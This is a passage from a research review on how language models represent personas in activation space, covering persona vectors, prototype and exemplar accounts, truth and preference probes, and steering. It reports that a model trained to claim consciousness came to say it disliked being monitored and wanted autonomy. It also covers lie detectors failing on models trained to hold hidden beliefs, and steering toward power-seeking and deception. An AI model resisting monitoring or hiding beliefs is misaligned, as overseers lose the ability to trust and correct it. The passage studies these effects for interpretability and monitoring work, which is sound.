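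They also found that the arrangement depends on the type of persona. Doctors, teachers and engineers formed dense, overlapping groups, while fictional characters lay in isolated neighbourhoods. The difference remained among personas in equally crowded parts of the map. So an average of several doctors may well be close to another doctor, while an average of several fictional villains could be close to none of those villains.

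### What personas share

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, studied single statements instead of averages. They gave Llama 3 8B statements that a person with a certain view or personality would or would not agree with. They then searched the 4,096 numbers in the last layer's activation for those that best separated the two kinds of statement. Five ethical views, including utilitarianism and moral nihilism, shared 17.6% of the numbers, and at most 1.4% were unique to any one view. Four political views shared only 9.4%, and up to 5.5% were unique to one view.

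Cintas and colleagues conclude that the model represents political views in more distinct places than ethical ones. But this conclusion depends on treating each number in the model's activations separately, and two directions can use the same numbers and still be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. The method also had trouble telling a persona from others on the same topic. For nine of the 14 personas, only 42% to 63% of the statements it picked out belonged to that persona. The model was only reading these statements, which may differ from writing in character.

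In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The model they studied, Gemma 3 4B, responded to emotional messages as the default assistant or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories.

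After several rounds of filtering, the assistant and all four characters shared 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. One shared feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from all five, including the dog. Characters inside the stories almost entirely lacked the features for the assistant's traits. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds its own style and concepts in later layers. If so, subtracting the assistant's centroid should remove much of that core and leave what the character adds.

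*PersonaManifold* and the role map both place every persona in one fixed space. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) raises the possibility that adopting a persona also rearranges the space, by rotating the directions that represent other concepts. The model might then represent the same statement as harmful when playing the assistant and as beneficial when playing a more sympathetic character.

### Bounded regions or a continuum

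Beckmann and Butlin propose that a persona is a basin in activation space, meaning a bounded region that a model's activations tend to enter from many starting points and are hard to move out of. They use "persona" more narrowly than most researchers, for a stable profile of values and traits, and call anything shallower a role. A model can play Charles Darwin, for example, without having a Darwin persona. They cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which convincing historical roles left the model's internal representation of true and false claims largely intact. On this view, many of the 275 roles could be surface variations on a few personas.

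Beckmann and Butlin suggest three candidate regions: the default assistant, a harmful persona that emerges after several kinds of narrow training, and Aura, the character that claims to be conscious. Post-training favours the assistant, and a user has to work to draw the model away from it. For Aura, they cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious. The model also began to say that it wanted autonomy and disliked being monitored, although it had not been directly trained to say so.

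They also note that the model's position on the Assistant Axis fluctuates from token to token while it writes as Aura, without Aura disappearing. This shows that Aura occupies a region rather than a single point, but not that the region has an edge, because activations would fluctuate in a smooth continuum too. Evidence for an edge would be a gap between personas where activations rarely fall, or a tendency for activations in between to return to one side or the other.

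Some evidence points to gaps between personas. The incoherent blends in *PersonaManifold* suggest that parts of the space between them are empty. Danilov and colleagues found a feature that works much like a switch between the detached assistant and an immersed character. It was active in 7.7% of the assistant's responses and in 91% to 100% of each character's, and when active it was about as strong for the assistant as for the characters. A gradual transition would have produced many weak activations.

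Most evidence of a pull comes from work on other subjects. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when a model talks to itself, its conversations settle into a bounded region, and repeated runs return to a similar one. But these regions distinguish one model from another, and how a model typically ends a conversation may have little to do with personas. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) finds that a model's layers draw natural activations into basins and actively separate neighbouring groups. This makes bounded regions more plausible in general, but the basins could just as well correspond to words or topics as to personas.

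Other results fit a continuum better. Along the curved path from one persona to another, coherence stayed within 0.06 of its value at the ends, and the intermediate characters were believable people. If a few basins divided the whole space, one might expect an abrupt change somewhere along that path. Danilov and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B drifted into immersion over several turns of an emotional conversation, while Gemma switched at once.

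Persona activations most plausibly form a fairly continuous space with a few basins, which are regions the model tends to settle into. This can't be tested while steering is on, because steering holds the model in place. A better experiment would be to steer a model partway between two personas for a few turns, then stop steering and let the conversation continue. The model should move towards one of the personas if there are basins, and stay roughly where it was or wander if the space is continuous.

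### Richer descriptions bring personas closer together

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding detail to persona descriptions brought the personas closer together, an effect they named persona manifold collapse. They began with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style, background and other details. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell 59%, from 14.4 to 5.9. It fell 54% to 55% in two other instruction-tuned models, but only about 23% to 35% in models without instruction tuning. Neither rewording the descriptions nor changing their length explained the effect.

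Averaging could explain much of this contraction. Suppose each attribute shifts the activation independently and by a similar amount. If the model adds these shifts, going from two attributes to six should increase the typical distance between personas by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 73%. If it averages them, each attribute counts for a third as much, and the distance should shrink by the same factor, or 42%. The contraction therefore suggests that models average a persona's attributes instead of adding them. But attributes evidently don't all count equally, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that some combinations, such as education with gender, kept personas further apart than others did.

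Behaviour becomes more uniform as well. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them complete a 44-item personality questionnaire. They measured how tightly the answers clumped, using a statistic that is about 0.5 for naturally scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clumps. The statistic was 0.57 for 2,058 human participants and between 0.65 and 0.91 for seven of the eight models. The eighth model's answers were evenly spread but lay almost entirely outside the human range.

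The models that followed their instructions most faithfully produced the most exaggerated populations. In these models, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than 6 standard deviations. Among people, a difference of 2 is considered huge. This looks like a prototype, with one typical extravert standing in for many individual ones. But the prompts assigned each trait a low, neutral or high level, and the human participants received no such labels, so the prompts may have caused some of the clumping.

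The clumping also depends on the task. One model, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle answer to 84% of the personality items, yet its answers to moral dilemmas were the most varied of all. Training can matter too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that prompted personas varied along slightly fewer directions after fine-tuning on insecure code.

The shrinking distances between persona activations don't prove that personas become harder to tell apart. If each persona's responses also move 59% closer together, the personas overlap no more than before. Bhattacharyya and colleagues averaged each persona's activations over all the questions, so their distances don't show whether this happens.

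### The data were averaged first

The same problem affects most of the maps. Write the activation for persona $p$ on question $j$ as

$$h_{pj} = \mu + a_p + b_j + e_{pj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is the general effect of the persona, $b_j$ is the effect of the question, and $e_{pj}$ is the effect specific to this persona's answer to this question. When all personas answer the same $n$ questions, $b_j$ adds the same amount to every persona's average, so it cancels when personas are compared. Averaging also divides the variance of the $e_{pj}$ term by $n$ if its values are independent.

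Suppose that $a_p$ has a variance of 1 and $e_{pj}$ a variance of 9. The persona then accounts for 10% of the variance among single answers to the same question, 82% among averages over 40 answers, as in *PersonaManifold*, and 99% among averages over 1,200, as in the role map. Averaging would therefore make the map look tidy even if single responses were widely scattered. Averaging is a sensible way to find out how personas relate to each other, but it removes $e_{pj}$, which would contain the evidence if a persona consisted of several distinct kinds of response. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single average per persona hides this variation.

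Some of the studies contain some evidence of variation within a role that averaging would remove. Lu and colleagues obtained between 377 and 463 vectors per model from 275 roles, with at most two per role, so at least 102 roles in every model had both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector. The same role often produced two recognisably different kinds of response, which a single centroid would have mixed.

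The English teacher in Danilov and colleagues' experiment is an even clearer case. A second feature linked to immersion was active in nearly all responses by the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% of the teacher's. Its peak strength averaged 202 in that 45% and was zero in the rest. The average over all her responses was 91, which makes the teacher look half-immersed, although her responses fell into two groups. This is one feature in one small model, but a persona vector would conceal this kind of split.

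*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of spread within a persona. It examines the neurons that respond to a personality trait in different situations. Within one trait, the patterns for the two most distant situations were about as far apart as the patterns for distinct personalities. The typical distance between situations may be much smaller.

A persona's activations can vary widely even when its behaviour is consistent. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The assigned persona explained about 90% of the variance in symptom scores, and differences between repeated conversations explained about 7%. But a symptom score summarises many answers, so two quite different conversations can get the same score. *SPASM* (2026) converted the text of whole conversations into vectors and found that a persona's conversations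 were often more scattered when two different models talked to each other.

In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) had GPT-4o complete a 50-item personality questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, then compared the averaged trait scores with the pattern of correlations within each completed questionnaire, which averaging discards. Shuffling the questions degraded the averaged scores by 21% and the correlation pattern by 42%. When the questionnaires shared the same order, the correlation pattern recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for the averaged scores. The averages were more robust to shuffling but carried less information about the persona when the question order was the same. It is not yet known whether this is also true of activations.

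It is also unclear what should count as a single case. Taylor and colleagues note that "the neighbour's dog" could be one exemplar of a dog or a summary of many encounters with it. A response is ambiguous in the same way, because researchers usually average over its tokens. The switch-like feature in Gemma was active on 1% to 3% of tokens. A feature with a strength of 60 on 2% of tokens adds 1.2 to the response's average, so even maps of single responses could miss it.

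### The missing test

No published study appears to have fitted prototype and exemplar models to the activations of individual in-character responses. The closest is *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, which compared the two kinds of model on everyday objects. Researchers could make the same comparison for personas with existing methods.

Researchers could take 12 kinds of harmful character, write ten prompts for each, and ask 50 questions under every prompt, which gives 6,000 responses. They would keep each response as a separate point, subtract the average activation for its question, and reduce the points to a few dozen dimensions, because density estimates are unreliable in thousands. They would then fit three models to the points: a single bell curve (a prototype), a mixture of several (clusters), and a small bump on every point (exemplars).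 The best model gives the highest probability to responses left out of the fit.

The result could depend on which responses researchers hold out for testing. If they hold out one response at a time, the exemplar model will match it to near-copies from the same prompt. The model would then fit better for much the same reason that it fitted people's choices on practised items so well. Researchers should therefore hold out whole prompts, and then whole kinds of character. They should also run the comparison on artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance, to see how often it finds clusters that aren't there.

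This would show how the cases are arranged, but not whether the language model uses the arrangement. To test that, researchers could choose activations on which the fitted prototype and exemplar models disagree. Some would lie near the centre of the harmful responses but far from any individual response, and others near a few individual responses but far from the centre. Researchers would insert each activation into the language model and score the resulting text. On the prototype account, the central activations should produce the more harmful character, and on the exemplar account, the ones near individual responses should. An activation far from any individual response might also make the text incoherent for reasons unrelated to personas, so the experiment would need a control using equally isolated activations derived from neutral responses.

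## Does a trait keep the same vector when the persona or the extraction method changes?

Researchers usually extract a trait vector from the default assistant, then apply it to whatever character the model is writing as. If they repeat the extraction on another character, they get a different vector. But the assistant's vector often remains somewhat effective at detecting and steering the trait in other characters, because two vectors can differ in most respects and still share a useful component. Vectors seem to transfer better to personas created by a prompt than to those created by further training.

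### Re-extracting a trait under another persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests this most directly. The researchers prompted a model to adopt different personas and extracted trait vectors under each one. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also correlated with differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well probes worked. The researchers infer that probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from the assistant persona, which is where monitoring matters most.

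A persona's general effect on activations can't explain this, because the recipe subtracts it. Suppose persona $p$ shifts every activation by $a_p$, and the trait adds a part $t$ that is the same for everyone and a part $i_p$ that is particular to this character:

$$v_p = (\mu + a_p + t + i_p) - (\mu + a_p) = t + i_p$$

An assertive nurse who insists that a doctor recheck a dose and an assertive pirate who bellows orders share $t$ and differ in $i_p$. If their trait vectors differ, $i_p$ is not zero, so the trait is not a single fixed shift shared by all characters. This result would be compatible with clusters, scattered exemplars or a curved surface. Researchers could try to distinguish these by comparing trait vectors across many personas. On a curved surface, the vectors should become steadily less alike as the personas do, while clusters should produce groups of similar vectors, with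 similarity dropping suddenly between groups.

Some of the difference between any two vectors is sampling error. Let $L$ be the length of the true vector, $T$ the total variance of activations within each group, and $n$ the number of responses per group. Two independent estimates of the same vector then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{L^2}{L^2 + 2T/n}$$

If the data have 1,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and the true vector has a length of 6, two estimates of that vector would have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.64 with 100 responses and 0.95 with 1,000. A researcher can measure the error by splitting one persona's responses in half and comparing the vectors from the two halves. Random error alone is unlikely to produce consistent differences across traits, although a persona that yields few usable responses would have a noisy vector for every trait.

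### One preference direction for several personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found more in common between personas. They offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to do, and turned the choices into a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks. They fitted a linear probe to predict the score from the activation at the end of the task prompt. For the default assistant, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores of new tasks at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from topics left out of the fit.

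Next they applied the assistant's probe to other prompted personas. For every persona they tried, the probe predicted the persona's preferences better than the assistant's own scores did. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should not be able to do this. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's preferences, but at +0.24 with the probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations.

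Gilg and colleagues also had the model process 500 harmful responses and 500 harmless ones on matching topics. On average, the probe scored the harmless responses 4.52 higher under the assistant persona and the harmful ones 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The words of the evil prompt might have caused this reversal, so they fitted a second probe to representations from a text-embedding model, which encodes what a text is about. Under the evil persona, that probe still scored the harmless responses 1.01 higher.

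Steering with the assistant's preference vector also worked across personas. Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Changing the steering strength from its most negative to its most positive setting raised the model's chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six prompted personas.

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences, and each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. The full version of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* claims only that some preference information transfers across personas. That fits these results better than the paper's workshop abstract, which called the representation "largely shared".

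### How both results can hold

Suppose each persona's trait vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and a persona-specific part of length 4, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. Each vector then has length 5, and any two have a cosine similarity of $9/25 = 0.36$. Someone comparing the vectors will conclude that each persona represents the trait mostly in its own way.

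But a probe along the assistant's vector still works on the other personas. It separates responses with the trait from responses without it by 5 units for the assistant and by $9/5 = 1.8$ units for the others. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off halfway between the two groups classifies 99% of the assistant's responses correctly and 82% of another persona's, as long as the researcher resets the cut-off for each persona. A probe along the shared part alone would classify 93% of responses correctly for every persona.

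Cosine similarity reflects every difference in direction between two vectors, while a transfer test depends only on their components along one direction. In this example, the cosine also equals the fraction of each vector's squared length that the two share. Once corrected for sampling error, it therefore estimates how much of a trait a single prototype could represent.

Preferences may also transfer better than traits because two characters can like opposite things and still represent liking in the same way, as two critics can use the same five-star scale and disagree about every film. An assertive nurse and an assertive pirate, by contrast, have to be assertive in some common sense. Steering on open-ended prompts fits this explanation. The same preference vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it did not make the assistant measurably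 more evil. Many personas use this kind of direction, so finding it in all of them is little evidence that any one persona is a prototype.

### What a persona does to the truth

A statement's truth does not depend on who says it, so truth probes can show whether a persona changes more than style and preferences. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave 15 historical personas, including Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. They scaled their truth probe so that its scores averaged 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones.

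After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model identified as the persona 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. The model also gave these beliefs up easily, defending them only 14% of the time when a user replied that many experts disagreed. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin withdraws the claim about the aether while staying in character, explaining that he is no physicist.

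Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and fitted a classifier that scores an answer as factual or not from the activation at the word "yes" or "no". To keep the classifier from simply tracking which answer the model expected to give, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and the model was answering everything wrongly. They then measured a margin, the score $\phi$ of the factual answer minus that of the false one, summed over questions:

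$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(h_i^{+}) - \phi(h_i^{-})\right]$$

Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", so the classifier now scored the supposedly false answers as the factual ones. The factual answer about qualia is open to dispute, but the same thing happened in a conversation about chakras in which the chatbot ends up calling itself a god. It also happened when Gemma had written its own side of the consciousness conversation. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

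Adding one fixed persona vector to every activation could not turn the margin negative. The classifier's score has the form $\phi(h) = w \cdot h + b$, so adding a vector $c$ to both activations for a question leaves their difference unchanged:

$$\phi(h^{+} + c) - \phi(h^{-} + c) = w \cdot (h^{+} - h^{-})$$

The conversation must therefore have affected the two answers to a question differently, mainly for questions close to its topic. An exemplar account predicts this if the stored cases are earlier turns, since a question about qualia resembles those turns and a question about sound in a vacuum does not. But a model that had summarised the character as "claims to be conscious" could give the same answers. The result is clearer evidence against a constant shift than for exemplars.

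Truth readings reversed in the study by Lampinen and colleagues but barely moved in the one by Sturgeon and colleagues. Where the activations were read may be part of the reason. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's turn. But who is speaking can't fully explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results after moving the statements to the model's turn. The content of the context may matter more. A long conversation about consciousness keeps supplying claims about the subject of the later questions, whereas a prompt telling the model to be Darwin need not mention the aether.

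### Reading a persona and producing its answers

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether changes in a truth probe's readings cause changes in a model's answers, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction, which alone does not show that one change caused the other.

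Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by between 0% and 13%. In a model whose rate of affirming falsehoods had risen from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that increase would still leave the rate at 57%. A second truth probe, placed where the model gives its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, so a direction can predict the answers closely without causing much of the change in them.

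Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe that separates falsehoods a persona would endorse from falsehoods it would reject. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the model has information about what the character would say that the truth direction does not carry. The answers in Ghosh's experiment might come from this endorsement direction instead, and removing it would show whether they depend on it.

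A model can hold the same information in several directions, so removing one as a test might change nothing even if the model uses that information. Gilg and colleagues found multiple perpendicular probes that all tracked the assistant's preferences. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less confident about the mechanism than about the effect.

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to change behaviour, not whether the model needs it. In Gemma, adding the preference vector changed the model's choices. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe predicted the model's preferences even better than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering with it did not shift choices comparably. Even within Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. Lampinen and colleagues report that steering along one direction can have dramatically different effects at different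 points in a conversation.

This limits what probes can contribute to the dispute between prototype and exemplar accounts. A persona's activations might cluster neatly along every direction that a probe measures, while the model produces the persona's answers in some other way, perhaps by recalling particular cases.

### Prompted and trained personas

Most of the successful transfers involve personas created by a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Training can change the directions themselves. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried Open Character Training, a longer procedure that first trains a model to prefer answers based on a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs 62% of the time, up from 14%, and reasoned from them in 70% of follow-up questions, up from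 35% after the simpler fine-tuning.

The truth direction also rotated. A probe fitted after this training had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after the simpler fine-tuning. The original probe could still detect that the model had come to represent the persona's false beliefs as more true relative to falsehoods the persona would reject. It did not detect that the model had also come to represent modern truths rejected in the persona's era as less true. A retrained probe did, and in a behavioural test the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Training that causes emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction.

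Gilg and colleagues report that preference probes essentially failed to transfer in either direction between the default assistant in Qwen 3.5 122B and a version of the model fine-tuned to be a sadist. But their probes did transfer between several fine-tuned characters in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer. The type of training, the size of the model or the extremity of the character could explain the difference.

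Lie detectors show a similar contrast. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested them on 31 open models prompted to lie and 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. All the detectors did better on prompted lies as models became more capable, but every activation-based detector did much worse on the trained models. Researchers who validate a persona vector only on prompted characters may therefore overestimate how well it will work on a character produced by training.

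### Different prompts for the same trait

The extraction prompts also affect which aspects of a trait the vector captures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that character descriptions, dialogues and short stories each brought out different aspects of evil in OLMo-3-7B. They then tested the vector from each source on all three kinds of text. The table gives the average increase in the judge's evil score.

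| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

If each kind of text had its own evil cluster, each vector should work best on its own kind. Of the three separate vectors, only the one from descriptions did, and the one from dialogues was the least effective on dialogues. The kind of text being steered mattered far more than the source of the vector, and pooling the sources weakened steering only slightly. With 200 answers per test, the standard errors are roughly 1 to 2.5 points, so the smaller differences within a column may be chance. Overall, these results favour the view that the vectors share a part that produces most of the steering effect.

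Sampling error can make vectors from different prompts look less alike than they are, particularly if the judge's filter discards many responses. Suppose 80 pairs pass the filter for one kind of prompt and 20 for another. With the variance and vector length from the sampling-error example above, two estimates of the same true vector would have a cosine similarity of only 0.40. Real activations may be less noisy than this, and a split-half comparison would test whether they are.

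Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used a psychological scheme to sort the evil in the extraction responses into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare at every stage of pretraining, partly because the prompts seldom brought them out. A vector made from these responses therefore represents harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure much better than harm in the name of an ideal. Whether it would detect idealistic harm depends on how much that kind shares with the other two. Researchers could test this with the existing responses by holding out one subtype.

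A quite different extraction method gives similarly mixed results. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for single sparse-autoencoder features that represent personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter model. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of high-trait and low-trait reactions to the same situations, covering six aspects of the trait. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the 500 high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they paraphrased the text, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature evidently responds to more than particular words. Steering with the features also shifted the model's choices in both directions across a separate set of situations.

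A summary of a trait should behave that way, but the agreeableness feature was active in only 202 of 500 agreeable reactions. Perhaps it represents some forms of agreeableness, such as sympathy, and other features represent the rest. Checking which of the six aspects it misses would show whether the gaps follow a pattern, as the cluster account predicts.

### How the vectors change during pretraining

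The evil vector that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted early in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model, although it was very different from the final vector. Across traits, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, which is far above chance. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on.

The evil trait reached nearly its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Sadism also became more common in the evil responses early in training. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors also existed at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. However, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect when used to steer its chat version.

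Training gradually refines a rough direction, much as people in Smith and Minda's experiments learned a category's typical members before its exceptions. But the extraction method returns a single average at each checkpoint, and that average would change smoothly even if the model were accumulating separate cases. Individual responses would be more informative, because if the model starts with a prototype and adds exceptions later, responses from early checkpoints should form a single cluster, and distinct groups should appear only as pretraining continues.

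## Does steering work better with one average or with several local directions?

Several local directions often steer a model better than one average, but not consistently. An improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents personas as clusters or exemplars, because methods that adapt the direction to the input usually change other things too, such as the steering strength or the number of settings researchers can tune. For broad personality traits, a single average already works well.

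### Where one average works

The best results for averaged vectors come from *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They used the standard recipe to make ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Without steering, a judge scored the model's responses 45 out of 100 for being outgoing. The outgoing vector raised this to 85 at strength 1 and 98 at strength 2, and lowered it to 23 at strength −1. For most of the vectors, strength correlated above 0.9 with the model's score on a personality questionnaire.

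Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. On a separate benchmark with about 90 questions per trait, steering scored 9.60 on average, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning and 8.39 for a prompt containing a single adjective.

Steering changed some traits little. The self-interested vector raised its trait's score only from 8 to 21 at strength 2, and the dependable vector could not raise its score much because it was already 94. Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* found that adding a vector was the only one of several interventions that reliably strengthened and weakened all five traits in small Llama models. A closely related abstract, *The Steerable Self*, reports an increase in judge scores of about 25% at the best layer, so the near-perfect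 control in *PERSONA* may not be typical.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average judge scores for four of its five categories.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
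| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Averaging would explain this. To answer as Marie Curie, a model needs different facts for a question about her childhood than for one about radium. Averaging over many questions removes whatever is specific to one answer, so the vector can probably convey her manner but not the facts each answer needs. Since Curie is one character, this failure is not evidence for exemplars in the sense of several kinds of Curie.

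Coherence was also lower with steering than with prompting, averaging 49 out of 100 across all the trials, compared with about 88 for prompting. As steering strength increased, trait scores rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average over many inputs can hide failures on individual ones. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering worked well for some behaviours and not at all for others, and that on some inputs it had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun and colleagues examined why, using the same model, Llama 2 7B, and the same 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the answer that fits the behaviour over the answer that doesn't.

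Steering shifted behaviour the wrong way on about a third of the inputs. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviours to 50% for the least reliable. If the effects were normally distributed across inputs, a third being negative would put the average effect only 0.43 standard deviations above zero.

This counts against the simplest prototype account, in which one shift has the same effect on every input. Clusters could explain it, but so could a bias in the steering vector. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the fitting answer and, because of an imbalance in the training questions, also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of answering "A". The log-odds of the fitting answer then rise by 2.5 when that answer is "A" and fall by 0.5 when it is "B". If the questions are evenly split between the two, half of them move away from the fitting answer, even though the behaviour has a single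 direction. Bas and Novak note that Tan and colleagues found that such biases contribute substantially to the effect on individual inputs.

Besides directional agreement (how well the individual activation differences line up with the averaged vector), Braun and colleagues found a second predictor of success. This was how well the vector separates the two groups of activations, measured as the gap between their averages divided by their typical standard deviation:

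$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

Here $\mu^{\pm}$ and $\sigma_{\pm}$ are the means and standard deviations of the two groups along the vector. Bas and Novak found that separation had almost no predictive value across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045), but they measured it only by the gap between the means. Groups 10 apart with a standard deviation of 10 overlap more than groups 5 apart with a standard deviation of 1, so the two results don't conflict.

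In a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering fails because a constant shift is too simple to approximate behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That may be true, but low directional agreement doesn't establish it. Suppose every individual difference is the same true vector of length $L$ plus random noise with total variance $T$. Its expected cosine similarity with the true vector is then about

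$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2 + T}}$$

Suppose the true difference has length $L = 6$ and the noise has total variance $T = 2{,}000$ (two activations, each with 1,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 per dimension). The cosine similarity between one example's difference and the true direction would then be only about 0.13, even though there is a single direction and an average over 250 examples would recover it with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. (Braun and colleagues took both activations from the same question, which would cancel some of this noise.) Agreement and steering success may also be correlated partly because both increase with $L$, since a longer vector shifts the activations further at the same strength setting.

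The lengths of the individual differences, which Braun's thesis also examines, cannot show whether there is one direction or several either. In the earlier example with villains at (1, 4) and manipulators at (1, −4), every difference from neutral has a length of about 4.12, so a histogram of lengths would have a single peak even though the two directions are nearly opposite. A histogram of the cosine similarities between pairs of differences would have two peaks, one near 1 for pairs from the same cluster and one near −0.88 for pairs from different clusters. With one direction and random noise, the similarities would all fall around one low value.

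Braun and colleagues also compared seven ways of prompting the model for the same behaviour. The resulting vectors steered about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were between 0.07 and 0.86. This supports the mathematical argument that many different vectors can steer equally well. The vectors differed partly because some prompts already contained the answer when the researchers recorded the activation and others did not. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, because repeated estimates from 200 to 500 examples of the same prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99.

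### Following a curve

If a constant shift is too simple, a more flexible method should do better. *Curveball Steering* uses kernel principal component analysis, which adds products of the coordinates as extra features before it looks for the main directions. A straight line in the enlarged space can then correspond to a curve in the original one. The method has four steps:

1. Convert the training activations to the curved coordinates, average each class there, and take the difference between the averages.
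2. Convert the current activation to the same coordinates and move it along that difference.
3. Convert the result back to an ordinary activation.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the curved coordinates could not represent.

The researchers compared this with a single averaged direction in two small models. The first four rows below show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that fits the behaviour. The other rows show the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

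| Behaviour or trait | Llama, curve | Llama, average | Phi, curve | Phi, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
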